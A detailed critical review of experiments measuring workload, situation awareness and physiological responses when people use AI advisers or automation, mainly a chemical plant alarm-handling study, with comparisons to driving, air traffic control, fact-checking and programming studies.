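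The faster responses did not clearly lead to better outcomes. In the preprint, Abbas and colleagues found that the groups hardly differed in how often the plant ended up safe, shut down, overheated or with air in the methanol tank.

The third fault was the hardest to handle with the AI. The best cooling setting kept changing, so participants had to keep adjusting the cooling while they dealt with the alarms. In the journal version, Abbas and colleagues report that participants using the AI were less accurate in this scenario than in the easier ones, and rated their workload higher. They suggest that either full automation or manual control might work better when a person can't keep up with the recommendations. An adviser for alarm floods may therefore need to give fewer, more stable instructions, even if they are slightly less precise.

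The results for "overall performance" are much less useful. The researchers graded people by recovery time, with the fastest quarter counting as optimal, the next quarter as good and everyone else as poor, so half the participants would be graded poor even if all of them had saved the plant. The preprint also reports higher overall performance for the group without the AI, while the journal version reports it for the group with the AI, and neither explains the difference.

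### Workload

The preprint reports lower workload with the AI, both on the NASA-TLX and on a separate question about how complex the task was. Abbas and colleagues rescaled each measure to run from 0 to 1, averaged it over the three scenarios, and compared the groups on a radar plot. They did not test whether the differences could be due to chance.

The journal version adds t-tests and a strict correction for multiple comparisons, but uses them to select correlations between measures. A t-test compares two averages, so it can't show whether two measures are correlated. The journal version still doesn't report whether the groups' workload ratings differed significantly.

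Mietkiewicz and colleagues found that frustration was significantly lower with the AI, but the overall NASA-TLX score and the other five ratings did not differ significantly.

They nevertheless conclude that the adviser can reduce cognitive workload. Lower frustration is a benefit, but it doesn't show that people had less to think about, and one significant result out of six could be a false positive. The results also don't rule out an effect on overall workload, because a comparison of groups of 23 and 25 people can reliably detect only differences of about 0.8 standard deviations or more.

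There is also some doubt about how the index was scored. The data article describes it as the average of six ratings from 1 to 7, but the formula in the methods paper by Amazu and colleagues appears to take the square root of that average, which would turn a score of 4 into 2. The data article also describes every scale, including Performance, as running from low to high, and does not mention reversing the Performance item.

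### Two SART formulas

The preprint reports in its abstract and conclusion that situation awareness increased with the AI. However, its results section reports that SART scores were lower with the AI and that awareness was "effectively lower", and the discussion is consistent with those results. All of these statements remain in the journal version.

Both versions also print this formula for SART:

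SART Understanding = SART Demand − SART Supply

The printed formula sets understanding equal to demand minus supply. This can't be right, because a footnote defines understanding as the sum of the last three ratings. The usual formula is understanding − (demand − supply), so the equals sign could be a typing error for the first minus sign.

The difference matters because the AI was meant to make the situation less demanding. Suppose a participant's demand rating drops from 15 to 9 with the AI, while supply stays at 19 and understanding at 12:

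| | Without the AI | With the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Demand | 15 | 9 |
| Supply | 19 | 19 |
| Understanding | 12 | 12 |
| Usual formula: 12 − (demand − supply) | 16 | 22 |
| Printed formula: demand − supply | −4 | −10 |

With the printed formula, the index falls by six points only because the participant found the situation less demanding. If the researchers used that formula, the lower SART scores in the AI group could be a sign that the adviser worked. If they used the usual formula and demand fell, supply and understanding together must have fallen by more than demand did.

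The papers don't show for certain which formula the researchers used. The data article gives no formula. Abbas and colleagues cite the methods paper for their formula, and in that paper Amazu and colleagues give the usual one, so a typing error is more likely than a wrong calculation.

Anyone who has the unscaled scores can check which formula was used. With ratings from 1 to 7, the usual formula gives scores from −14 to 46 and the printed one gives scores from −25 to 17, so a single score above 17 would rule out the printed formula and one below −14 the usual formula. Recalculating one participant's index from the ten ratings would also show which was used.

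Even with the correct formula, the result may not be usable. Mietkiewicz and colleagues found no significant difference between the groups' SART results. The safest reading is that the SART results from this experiment are not good evidence that the AI raised or lowered awareness.

### Different questions for the two groups

The researchers also asked participants three questions aloud during each scenario, based on SPAM. They scored each answer for awareness from 1 to 5, instead of timing right and wrong answers as SPAM normally requires. The scores therefore depend on the researchers' judgement, though not on how well informed the participants felt.

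Participants with the AI scored significantly lower on the average of the three questions. Mietkiewicz and colleagues suggest that these participants relied too much on the adviser, while those who worked through the full procedures took longer but understood the situation better.

That may be true, but the two groups did not get the same questions. The methods paper lists these:

| | Without the AI | With the AI |
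|---|---|---|
| First question | Which of two alarms needs checking first, and why? | What is the AI adviser about? |
| Second question | Why did the alarm go off, and what do you intend to do? | What was the suggestion, and was it clear what to do and why? |
| Third question | What will now change in the plant, and why? | The same question |

A participant who understood the pressure drop perfectly could still give a vague answer to "What is the AI decision support system about?" The lower score on the first question was statistically significant, but it may reflect how the question was posed more than what participants understood. The groups did not differ significantly on the second question.

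The third question, which asked about projection, is the most informative because it was the same for both groups. People with the AI scored significantly lower on it, which is the best evidence in the experiment that the adviser reduced awareness. This effect is plausible because someone can enter a recommended value without working out what it will do to the plant.

But the scorers knew which participants had the AI, and the methods paper describes no answer key that would have limited the effect of their expectations. The timing of the questions also differed. According to the data article, the researchers usually asked them around the sixth, eighth and twelfth minutes, but asked the AI group right after specific actions. The plant may have been in a different state at those moments, and a participant who had just entered a value had less time to see its effect.

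The choice of questions also undermines Abbas and colleagues' more favourable finding that, within the AI group, people who acknowledged more suggestions had higher awareness scores. Two of the three questions were about the adviser or its suggestion, so people who paid attention to the panel would answer them better even if they knew no more about the plant.

### Pupils and pulse

Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues (2025), in *Physiological Impact Assessment of Decision Support Systems on Control Room Operators*, reanalysed the data from the watch and the eye tracker. They report 41 participants, 20 without the AI and 21 with it. They used analysis of covariance, which compares groups after allowing for differences in a baseline measurement, and give these averages:

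| | Pupil without AI | Pupil with AI | Pulse without AI | Pulse with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First fault | 3.63 mm | 3.30 mm | 82.7 | 74.2 |
| Second fault | 3.50 mm | 3.31 mm | 79.7 | 72.2 |
| Third fault | 3.62 mm | 3.31 mm | 80.5 | 71.5 |
| p-value for the difference between groups | .003 | | .148 | |

Pupils were significantly smaller with the AI, which Mietkiewicz and colleagues interpret as a sign of lower cognitive load. The pulse difference of about eight beats a minute looks large but was not significant.

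The paper describes these averages as adjusted for the baseline, but they don't fit its statistical results. For pulse, it reports a sum of squares of 56.6 for the difference between groups. If the analysis included 14 people without the AI and 17 with it, each measured three times, the adjusted difference would be only about 1.6 beats a minute. A similar calculation for pupil size gives a difference of about 0.1 mm, but the published averages differ by roughly 0.3 mm. They therefore appear to be unadjusted.

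If so, the AI group already had lower heart rates and smaller pupils at baseline, which accounts for most of both differences. Random assignment can easily produce such imbalances in groups this small. The journal version's conclusion that heart rates fell with the system is therefore not well supported, since it rests on a comparison between different people.

### Three rows from each person

The pupil and pulse results come from fewer people than the 41 they appear to cover. An analysis of covariance loses one degree of freedom for each quantity it estimates, and each of these estimated seven. The pulse analysis had 86 degrees of freedom left, so it must have used 93 rows of data. That is three rows each for 31 people, the number with watch data in the 2024 paper. The pupil analysis had 84 left, so it used 91 rows.

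The model includes group, scenario, their interaction and the baseline, but not the participant, so its p-value for a difference between groups is too small. For pulse, Mietkiewicz and colleagues also used standard errors that allow for unequal variation, but these don't correct for repeated measurements on the same participant.

How much this matters depends on how similar each person's three results are after the baseline adjustment. If they correlate at .5, the pupil p-value would rise from .003 to about .04, and if they correlate at .8, to about .07. The pupil difference may well remain significant in a proper analysis, but the evidence for it is much weaker than the published p-value suggests.

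There was no sign that the pupil difference varied between scenarios (p = .849), and the largest gap was in the first fault, not the third. The abstract nevertheless reports that the benefit appeared particularly in complex scenarios.

The abstract also reports consistent trends towards less stress in the other bodily measures. Skin conductance, which rises with sweating, was lower with the AI in the first two faults but higher in the third, and none of these differences was significant.

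### Other reasons for smaller pupils

Even a reliable difference in pupil size could have a cause other than workload. Both groups wore the same glasses, but they looked at different things. In the journal version, gaze maps from the alarms show that participants with the AI looked more at the suggestions, in the lower right of the support screen, than at the procedures, in the upper right. A difference in brightness or viewing angle between those two areas could have changed the measured pupil size.

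The baseline removes only some of these effects. It ran from the start of the scenario to the first critical alarm, with the panel already on the screen, so a constant difference in brightness would mostly cancel out. It would not remove a difference that arose because people turned to the suggestions once the alarms started.

The adviser may also have affected the baseline. It could display the cause of a fault before the first alarm, so some participants may have been reading or acting on its suggestions during the baseline. Adjusting for that baseline could hide part of the adviser's effect or exaggerate it.

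The alarm period also varied in length, because measurement stopped when the alarm ended. People who recovered quickly had shorter periods than those who struggled, and someone who prevented the alarm would have no period to measure. A fixed window, such as the first two minutes after the fault begins, would be easier to compare across people.

The pupil result may still be right. The AI group may have put in less effort, which would fit their lower frustration. But they may have done so because they had stopped trying to understand the plant, which would fit their lower scores on the third question. We can't tell from pupil measurements whether an operator's work has become easier or the operator has left it to the AI.

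### Predicting which operators will fail

Abbas and colleagues also tried to predict failures from the plant's logs. They used a hidden Markov model, which infers a hidden state from a sequence of observations. Every second, the model used plant readings, alarms and the participant's actions to assign the participant to one of three states. One state appeared only in people who went on to fail in the third fault, often well before they failed. They reported an accuracy of 95.8%.

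This would be a useful warning if it worked on new operators, but Abbas and colleagues don't describe testing the model on people whose data wasn't used to build it. They also don't say what the accuracy is a percentage of. It could be 46 correct predictions for 48 people, and if so, one or two different results would change it noticeably.

The model also does not measure workload or awareness. Overheating the reactor counted as a failure, and the inputs included the reactor's cooling settings, so the model may have predicted failure from the state of the reactor rather than that of the operator. Abbas and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet explored how the predicted failures relate to task load and awareness.

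Their comparisons of individual participants are more useful for generating ideas. Among six people with the AI, those who knew the industry better tended to prefer the procedures, while the least experienced followed the AI. One participant who ignored the AI and failed still gave it a high trust rating, perhaps because they thought its advice would have prevented the failure. Six people are too few to establish a pattern, but the difference by experience suggests that experienced operators might use the panel quite differently from students.

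### A study that compared people with themselves

Naderpour, Lu and Zhang (2016) avoided some of these problems in *A Safety-Critical Decision Support System Evaluation Using Situation Awareness and Workload Measures*. They also simulated part of a chemical plant, but had the same people work with and without the support system. They measured awareness with SAGAT and SART, and workload with the NASA-TLX. Participants had higher awareness, especially comprehension and projection, and lower workload when they used the system.

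Their design suits the question better because it compares each person with themselves, and because SAGAT's factual questions don't depend on a researcher's impression of how aware someone seems.

The two experiments' results are compatible, though one found better awareness and the other found signs of worse. Naderpour and colleagues designed their system to support awareness, while the formaldehyde plant's adviser mainly gave instructions. An operator may learn more from a display that explains a hazard than from one that supplies a valve setting. The difference could also come from the participants, the tasks or the measures, so testing this explanation would require an experiment with both kinds of support.

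### What the case establishes and how to rerun it

The formaldehyde experiment provides reasonable evidence that the adviser helped chemical engineering students act faster during two fairly simple faults. It provides weaker evidence that they were less frustrated and less able to say what would happen next. It doesn't establish that their overall workload fell or that they understood the plant better. It also provides little evidence about experienced operators, who might recognise a fault without help and notice bad advice sooner.

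The researchers could clear up some of the uncertainty without new participants. They could recalculate SART with the usual formula and publish the demand, supply and understanding scores separately. If understanding was lower with the AI, that would support the result of the spoken questions. They could also repeat the pupil and pulse analyses with a term for the participant and report averages that really are adjusted for the baseline.

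A rerun should then change the following:

- Both groups should answer the same factual questions at the same points in the fault. For example, the researcher could ask what the tank pressure will do if the pump returns to full power before the backup nitrogen starts. The panel should not display the answer, and whoever marks it should not know which group the person was in.
- One scenario should include wrong advice. The second fault already offers a natural way to do this, because the adviser first blames the control valve. If it kept to that diagnosis, the participant would set the valve by hand and see that the nitrogen flow stayed low. The researcher could then record whether they questioned the advice and switched to the backup.
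- The same people should work with and without the AI, in varied order. The first two faults are too similar for this, so the researchers would need new pairs of equally difficult ones.
- The group without the AI should have a panel of the same size, brightness and position, with neutral plant information in place of the suggestions. The pupil baseline should end before the adviser gives any advice.
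- Some participants should be working control room operators. Even a small group of them would show whether they use the panel in the same way as students.

The rerun should also keep what the first experiment did well. Its control group had the same alarms and procedures as the AI group, and the researchers recorded what people did, where they looked and what they said, as well as their ratings. They also made the data public, so other researchers can check the analyses.

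## What studies of AI assistance have found with these measures

Automated support usually lowers workload ratings, but a tool can raise them if it is unfamiliar or adds another screen to watch. The effect on situation awareness seems to depend on how people use the attention the support frees and whether they still choose the actions themselves. Most of the evidence about awareness comes from older research on automation, because recent studies of AI advice often don't test what people know about the situation.

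### A conflict detector for air traffic controllers

Willems and Heiney (2002), in *Decision Support Automation Research in the En Route Air Traffic Control Environment*, tested a tool that warns controllers of future conflicts between aircraft. Sixteen certified controllers handled simulated traffic with paper flight strips, electronic strips that flagged conflicts, or a full version that also let them try out changes to a flight plan. Traffic was heavy (about 35 aircraft) or lighter (about 25). Everyone worked both as the radar controller, who directs the aircraft, and as the data controller, who assists and uses the tool.

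According to the abstract, more automation raised workload and lowered awareness, but the detailed results are weaker. Automation had no significant effect on the NASA-TLX, only trends towards more time pressure and worse self-rated performance. The controllers also rated their workload from 1 to 10 every three minutes. Their average ratings did not differ significantly between the versions, but their peak ratings were higher with the full tool than with the limited one. They also reported working harder with the full tool than with paper strips. Both differences only just reached significance, and the study tested many outcomes.

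The awareness results were also mixed. On SAGAT, the controllers placed only about 20% of the aircraft correctly and remembered even fewer callsigns, which left little room for scores to drop further. According to the summary, awareness was lower with the limited version of the tool than with the full version or no tool, so it did not fall steadily as automation increased. An expert observer saw no effect of automation on the controllers' awareness, but mostly watched the radar controller, who was not the one using the tool.

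The gaze results are much clearer. Data controllers looked more at the radar when they had no tool, and more at the tool's display when they had the full version. The radar controller therefore had less help watching the radar. This loss matters most in heavy traffic, which is also when the controllers trusted the tool least.

None of the controllers had used the tool before. They had several days of training, but Willems and Heiney thought that using it still took conscious effort, whereas working with paper strips had become automatic. Workload might well have fallen after a few months of practice, but the experiment could not test this.

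### Driving with automation

There is far more evidence on driving. *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving on workload* (De Winter, Happee and colleagues, 2014) reviewed studies in simulators and real cars. Adaptive cruise control keeps a set distance from the car ahead while the driver steers. Highly automated driving also steers, and the driver no longer has to watch the road constantly.

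| | Manual | Adaptive cruise control | Highly automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average workload rating, 0 to 100 (32 studies) | 43.5 | 38.6 | 22.7 |
| Tasks completed on a screen in the car (12 studies) | 100% | 112% | 261% |

Workload, rated on the raw TLX or a single scale of mental effort, was lower than in manual driving in 22 of 24 studies of cruise control and in all 15 studies of highly automated driving. The drop in workload is therefore well established, but its size is less certain. Six of the results for highly automated driving came from experiments by Young and Stanton, in which average ratings fell from about 61 to 15.

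Automation seems to have reduced the visual demands on drivers more than the mental demands. Drivers completed far more on-screen tasks with automation, but the few studies that gave them a task without a screen, such as guessing an object by asking questions, found no significant benefit.

Heart rate was usually a little lower with automation, but it also falls as people settle into an experiment. In one simulator study that de Winter and colleagues describe, cruise control lowered heart rate by 1.7 beats a minute, but heart rate fell by 3.1 beats from the first half of the session to the second. Another study found heart rates of 82 beats a minute in manual driving and 76 in highly automated driving, but everyone drove manually first and with high automation last.

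Situation awareness was sometimes higher with automation and sometimes lower. In a small study with nine people per group, drivers with cruise control answered 83% of SAGAT questions correctly, compared with 68% for manual drivers. Soldiers looking for objects along the road spotted 47% of them in an automated convoy and 39% when they drove themselves. But when drivers had a second task, such as watching a video or reading a map, they noticed 63% of sudden roadside events with high automation and 77% without it.

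The automation was similar in these cases, but the drivers used their spare attention differently. A plant that installs an AI adviser should therefore decide what operators will do with the time it saves. A study of operators running one unit won't show how aware they will be if managers give them a second unit to run.

In *The effects of driving with different levels of unreliable automation*, De Winter, Stanton and colleagues (2016) found that imperfect automation reduced mental and physical demand, but that automated speed control frustrated drivers more than manual control did. Drivers responded quickly to obvious events such as a braking car, but often did not react when the automation failed at low speed.

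Results are less consistent for partial automation, which steers and controls speed but requires the driver to keep watching the road. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, describe earlier findings as mixed, with some studies reporting about the same workload as in manual driving. An AI adviser is similar to partial automation in that the operator is still responsible for catching its mistakes.

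### What happens as automation takes over more

Jamieson and Skraaning discuss a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. A system counted as more automated if it did more of a given step in a task or took over a later step, such as choosing an action instead of only analysing information.

The meta-analysis used rank correlations, which run from −1 to 1 and show how consistently an outcome rises or falls as automation increases.

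| Outcome | Average correlation with degree of automation | Experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | +.51 | 16 |
| Performance after it broke down | −.34 | 9 |
| Workload ratings | −.24 | 12 |
| Situation awareness | −.29 | 11 |

More automation tended to help until the automation failed, and then people who had relied on more of it did worse. The workload result was not quite significant (p = .056). Workload ratings fell in six experiments, rose in two and did not change in four. Situation awareness fell in five, rose in two and did not change in four.

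The awareness result is also partly circular. The meta-analysis judged awareness from SAGAT and SART scores, but also from certain errors, such as following wrong advice without noticing. Poor awareness can then be used to explain the same errors that were counted as evidence of it.

The trade-off looked sharpest in six experiments where the automation went from analysing information to choosing actions. The correlation was +.68 for routine performance and −.90 for performance after a breakdown, but the second figure seems to come from only two experiments. The idea is still plausible, since people can follow a recommendation without understanding the fault.

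Jamieson and Skraaning consider the selection of experiments reasonable but have reservations about using such data to predict performance in complex systems. Most of the participants were students doing laboratory tasks. A complete breakdown is also easier to recognise than wrong advice, since an adviser may look the same whether its diagnosis is right or wrong.

### Correct and incorrect advice

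Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Eyes Can't Always Tell*, compared correct and incorrect AI advice. Fifty-four people, mostly young women, each judged whether 12 claims were true or false after reading evidence. They had no AI for four claims, correct AI advice for four and incorrect AI advice for four. The correct and incorrect advice was similar in length and format.

| | No AI | Correct advice | Incorrect advice |
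|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive load (1 to 7) | 3.56 | 3.18 | 3.38 |
| Confidence (1 to 7) | 5.22 | 5.93 | 5.79 |
| Correct judgments | 78% | 77% | 82% |

Correct advice significantly lowered load ratings compared with both no AI and incorrect advice. The difference between incorrect advice and no AI was not significant. Even correct advice lowered the average rating by only 0.38 points, about 6% of the scale's range.

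Confidence rose by more than half a point with either kind of advice, while accuracy did not change significantly. The rise could reflect overconfidence, or people may have had good reason to feel surer because they had checked wrong advice against the evidence and rejected it. The accuracy figures suggest that people did not simply follow the AI, since they would then have done much better with correct advice and much worse with incorrect advice. They also rated the incorrect advice as less correct. Separating the two explanations would require reporting confidence separately for right and wrong judgments.

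People looked at the evidence less when the AI's advice was correct than when it was incorrect or when they had no AI. Sun and colleagues describe gaze with correct advice as more efficient. The unchanged accuracy fits that description, but people may also have looked at the evidence less because they had the advice panel to read. Pupils were larger without the AI, which could reflect effort or the different screen.

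Gaze was of little use in predicting who would make a mistake, although the paper also concludes that it can predict fairly reliably whether a judgment is right. Most of the paper's models were accurate about 79% of the time, but about 79% of the judgments were right, so a model that always predicted "right" would have done as well. The best model trained on gaze data from all conditions scored .62 on a measure of how well the models ranked right judgments above wrong ones, where guessing scores .50.

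Half of the advice in this experiment was wrong, which probably encouraged people to check all of it. With an adviser that is right 95% of the time, people might save much more effort but also catch fewer of its errors.

### Programming with a chat assistant

Burelli and colleagues had 60 computer science students in Bari and Copenhagen write two short programs in 20 minutes each, one with ChatGPT and one without. The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance but later changed some of the measures, including the eye measures.

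The study's main brain measure was the ratio of theta to alpha waves, two rhythms in the brain's electrical activity. The ratio usually rises with mental effort. It was 1.11 lower with the AI, a significant difference, but it was also 1.03 lower in the second task than in the first, so using the AI made about as much difference as having already done one task. Together, the AI and the order of the tasks explained only about 2% of the variation in the ratio.

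When Burelli and colleagues analysed the tasks separately, the brain difference appeared only in the first task. In the second, students with the AI blinked more. The researchers interpret both results as signs that students were less mentally engaged when using the AI. But each separate analysis compared one group of students with the AI to a different group without it, so the study lost the advantage of comparing people with themselves. Students may also have blinked more while waiting for ChatGPT to reply.

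Heart rate variability and skin conductance did not differ significantly. Only the 34 students in Bari wore the wristband that measured them, and wrist sensors measure heart rate variability poorly, so these results don't rule out an effect.

The students filled in the NASA-TLX after each task, and Burelli and colleagues tested whether the ratings predicted the quality of the programs. None of their four hypotheses was about whether the AI lowered the workload scores. The average of the six ratings did not predict quality, with or without the AI. Students who gave high Physical Demand ratings did worse, but only without the AI. This is a strange result for a typing task, and it is best to replicate it before trying to explain it. In these analyses, the AI had no significant effect on the quality of the programs.

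Burelli and colleagues cite other studies that help explain why an assistant may not feel or be easier to use. Mozannar and colleagues found that programmers spent 22% of their time verifying the AI's suggestions. Tang and colleagues found that people who knew code came from an AI performed better but had a higher workload, presumably because they checked it more carefully. In a trial by Becker and colleagues, experienced programmers took 19% longer with 2025 AI tools, but afterwards estimated that the tools had made them 20% faster.

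The assistants in these studies are already out of date. Burelli and colleagues' study used ChatGPT with GPT-4o mini, which was much weaker than current models, which can finish long programming tasks largely on their own. Users may need to correct better models less often, but each check could take longer because there is more code to read.

### Guidance that contains errors

In *Investigating Trust in AI and Overreliance on AI-Generated Guidance*, Rejc (2026) had people use a juice-mixing machine with instructions displayed through augmented reality. In the first study, 18 people had guidance from a highly accurate language model and 18 did not. Workload fell from task to task, perhaps because people were getting used to the equipment.

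In the second study, 18 people received guidance that contained errors. Those who trusted the AI more overrelied on it more often, performed worse, and spent less time checking other information. Trust fell after the early errors and then levelled off. With so few people, the correlations are uncertain, and they don't show that trust caused the poor performance. People who found the machine hard to understand may have had little choice but to trust the guidance.

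*Effects of Artificial Intelligence Decision Support Systems on Operator Trust and Workload*, a study of AI support on production lines, reports a trade-off similar to the one in the older automation research. As automation increased, workload fell, but so did operators' ability to respond quickly and accurately to unusual situations. The abstract gives no sample size or figures, so readers can't judge the size of either effect from it.

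### The results side by side

| Study and task | Comparison | Workload | Awareness and how it was measured | Eye and body data | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Willems and Heiney: air traffic control, 16 controllers | Paper strips, limited tool, full tool | No significant effect on the NASA-TLX; some other ratings higher with the full tool | Mixed results from SAGAT, self-ratings and an expert | Gaze moved from the radar to the tool | Where expert ratings differed, they favoured more automation |
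| de Winter and colleagues: driving, 32 workload studies | Manual, cruise control, high automation | 43.5, 38.6 and 22.7 out of 100 | Better or worse depending on other tasks; factual questions and detection of objects | Heart rate usually slightly lower; less time looking at the road with high automation | More tasks completed on a screen |
| Meta-analysis of 18 automation experiments | Lower and higher degrees of automation | Tended to fall | Tended to fall; factual tests, self-ratings and errors | Not included | Better in routine work, worse after a breakdown |
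| Sun and colleagues: checking facts, 54 people | No AI, correct advice, incorrect advice | 3.56, 3.18 and 3.38 out of 7 | Not measured | Fewer looks at the evidence with correct advice | No significant difference |
| Burelli and colleagues: programming, 60 students | With and without ChatGPT | NASA-TLX collected, but no main test of the AI's effect on it | Not measured | Small differences in brain waves and blinking, none in heart or skin | No significant difference |
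| Rejc: operating a machine, studies of 36 and 18 people | With and without AI guidance, then guidance with errors | Fell from task to task in the first study | Not measured | Less checking by people with more trust | Worse among people with more trust |
| *Effects of Artificial Intelligence Decision Support Systems on Operator Trust and Workload*: production lines | Different levels of AI support | Fell as automation increased | Abstract mentions awareness but names no test | No figures in the abstract | Weaker response to unusual situations |

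Automation reduced workload most when it took over a whole part of the job, such as steering. Advice reduced it much less, because people still had to read the advice and make the decision. In both air traffic control and fact-checking, people looked less at the original information when they had support. The two experiments that compared performance with and without AI advice found no significant improvement.

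### Why the effects on workload differ

The quality of advice matters. Sun and colleagues' comparison is good evidence of this because the same people got both kinds of advice in the same format. But even correct advice saved little effort, probably in part because people had to check it. Tang and colleagues found that more careful users had a higher workload, so a low workload score is not always a good sign, since operators can lower their workload by not checking the advice.

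To measure how much checking adds to workload, a researcher could give some operators advice that they have to verify and others the same advice with a guarantee that it is correct. If workload falls much further in the second group, checking accounts for most of the difference. The guarantee would have to be true, so this works only in a simulator where the researcher controls the faults.

Novelty is a good explanation for the air traffic results, and Rejc's participants also found the work easier as they went on. It explains less in Burelli and colleagues' study, because about 82% of the students already used AI every day. Researchers can test this explanation by repeating the comparison over several weeks. If the tool's disadvantage shrinks while ratings without the tool stay the same, people were probably still learning to use it at first.

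Short sessions could hide harms as well as benefits. Fact-checkers saw eight pieces of advice in an hour, which is hardly enough to make them complacent. Yet in one driving experiment that de Winter and colleagues describe, many people complained of drowsiness during automated drives of about ten minutes, and they took 1.7 seconds to respond to a red lamp, compared with 1.1 seconds when driving manually. A control room operator may get months of correct advice before the adviser makes a serious mistake. An afternoon-long experiment can't reproduce that, so it probably underestimates how many operators would miss the mistake.

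### How often awareness goes unmeasured

The older studies in the table measured situation awareness more thoroughly than the recent ones. Willems and Heiney used SAGAT and several other methods. De Winter and colleagues included tests of whether drivers noticed and understood what was around them, and deliberately left out self-ratings such as SART. Sun and colleagues, Burelli and colleagues, and Rejc did not test awareness.

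Part of the reason is that nothing changes while someone reads a claim and its evidence, so a standard awareness test would make little sense. But the researchers could still have hidden the evidence and asked participants what it said. In programming studies, they could have asked what the new code does and what would happen if a payment failed.

Measures of gaze and confidence don't fill this gap, because the air traffic controllers who looked less at the radar may have got some of the same information from the tool, and confidence rose in the fact-checking study without any gain in accuracy.

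In the chemical plant experiment, only the answers to the spoken questions suggested that people with the AI were less able to predict what would happen next.

### Less effort or less engagement

When an AI assistant lowers workload, people may be reaching the same understanding with less effort, or they may be less engaged and have stopped doing some of the thinking that understanding depends on. Either could lead to lower NASA-TLX scores, smaller pupils and fewer looks at the evidence.

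Burelli and colleagues describe the same brain and blink results as lower workload in some places and as reduced engagement in others. The measurements fit either description. A student who lets ChatGPT write routine code while planning the rest of the program may put in less effort but stay engaged, while one who pastes in the whole task and waits may also be less engaged.

These outcomes could tell the two apart in the control room:

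| Outcome | Less effort, still engaged | Less engaged |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about the plant with all screens hidden | As many correct answers as without the adviser | Fewer correct answers, especially about causes and what comes next |
| Response to a wrong diagnosis | Notices that the readings don't fit | Follows the diagnosis |
| Gaze before the decision | Fewer looks, but still at the readings that matter | Few or no looks at those readings |
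| A second fault | Notices it sooner, thanks to the spare attention | Notices it no sooner, or later |
| The same kind of fault later, without the adviser | Can still find the cause | Struggles to find the cause |

No single row is decisive, because an operator may follow a wrong diagnosis after thinking hard about it, or fail later because they never had the skill. The comparison therefore needs operators who did the same work without the adviser. If those with the adviser report less workload but answer the questions and handle the wrong diagnosis as well as the others, they have probably saved effort without losing awareness of the plant's state.

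How well people later perform without AI takes longer to test but may matter most. Burelli and colleagues cite an experiment by Shen and Tamkin in which people who used AI for unfamiliar programming tasks scored 17% lower on a later skills test, with the largest losses among those who had left everything to the AI. In a study by Sankaranarayanan, people with unrestricted AI built programs as productively as people whose use was more structured, but 77% of the unrestricted group failed when they later had to maintain the programs without AI, compared with 39% of the structured group. A workload questionnaire given right after the first task could not have shown this difference in later performance.

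None of the studies in the table involved doctors or people who supervise AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves. The balance between effort and engagement could be different for these groups. An AI that writes a doctor's notes takes over typing, so it may let the doctor pay more attention to the patient. But writing notes may help the doctor remember and think through the case. A trial could give doctors the NASA-TLX after each consultation, then ask them about the patient's medicines and treatment plan before they see the AI's draft. A trial of AI that reads medical images should include some images that the AI has marked wrongly.

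Someone supervising several AI agents could have a low average workload score because they have little to do for long stretches, even if they can't keep up when two agents need help at once. A researcher could use SAGAT to ask the supervisor what each agent has changed, why, and what it will do next. Some of the agents should make plausible mistakes, so the researcher can check whether a supervisor who reports a low workload has noticed them.
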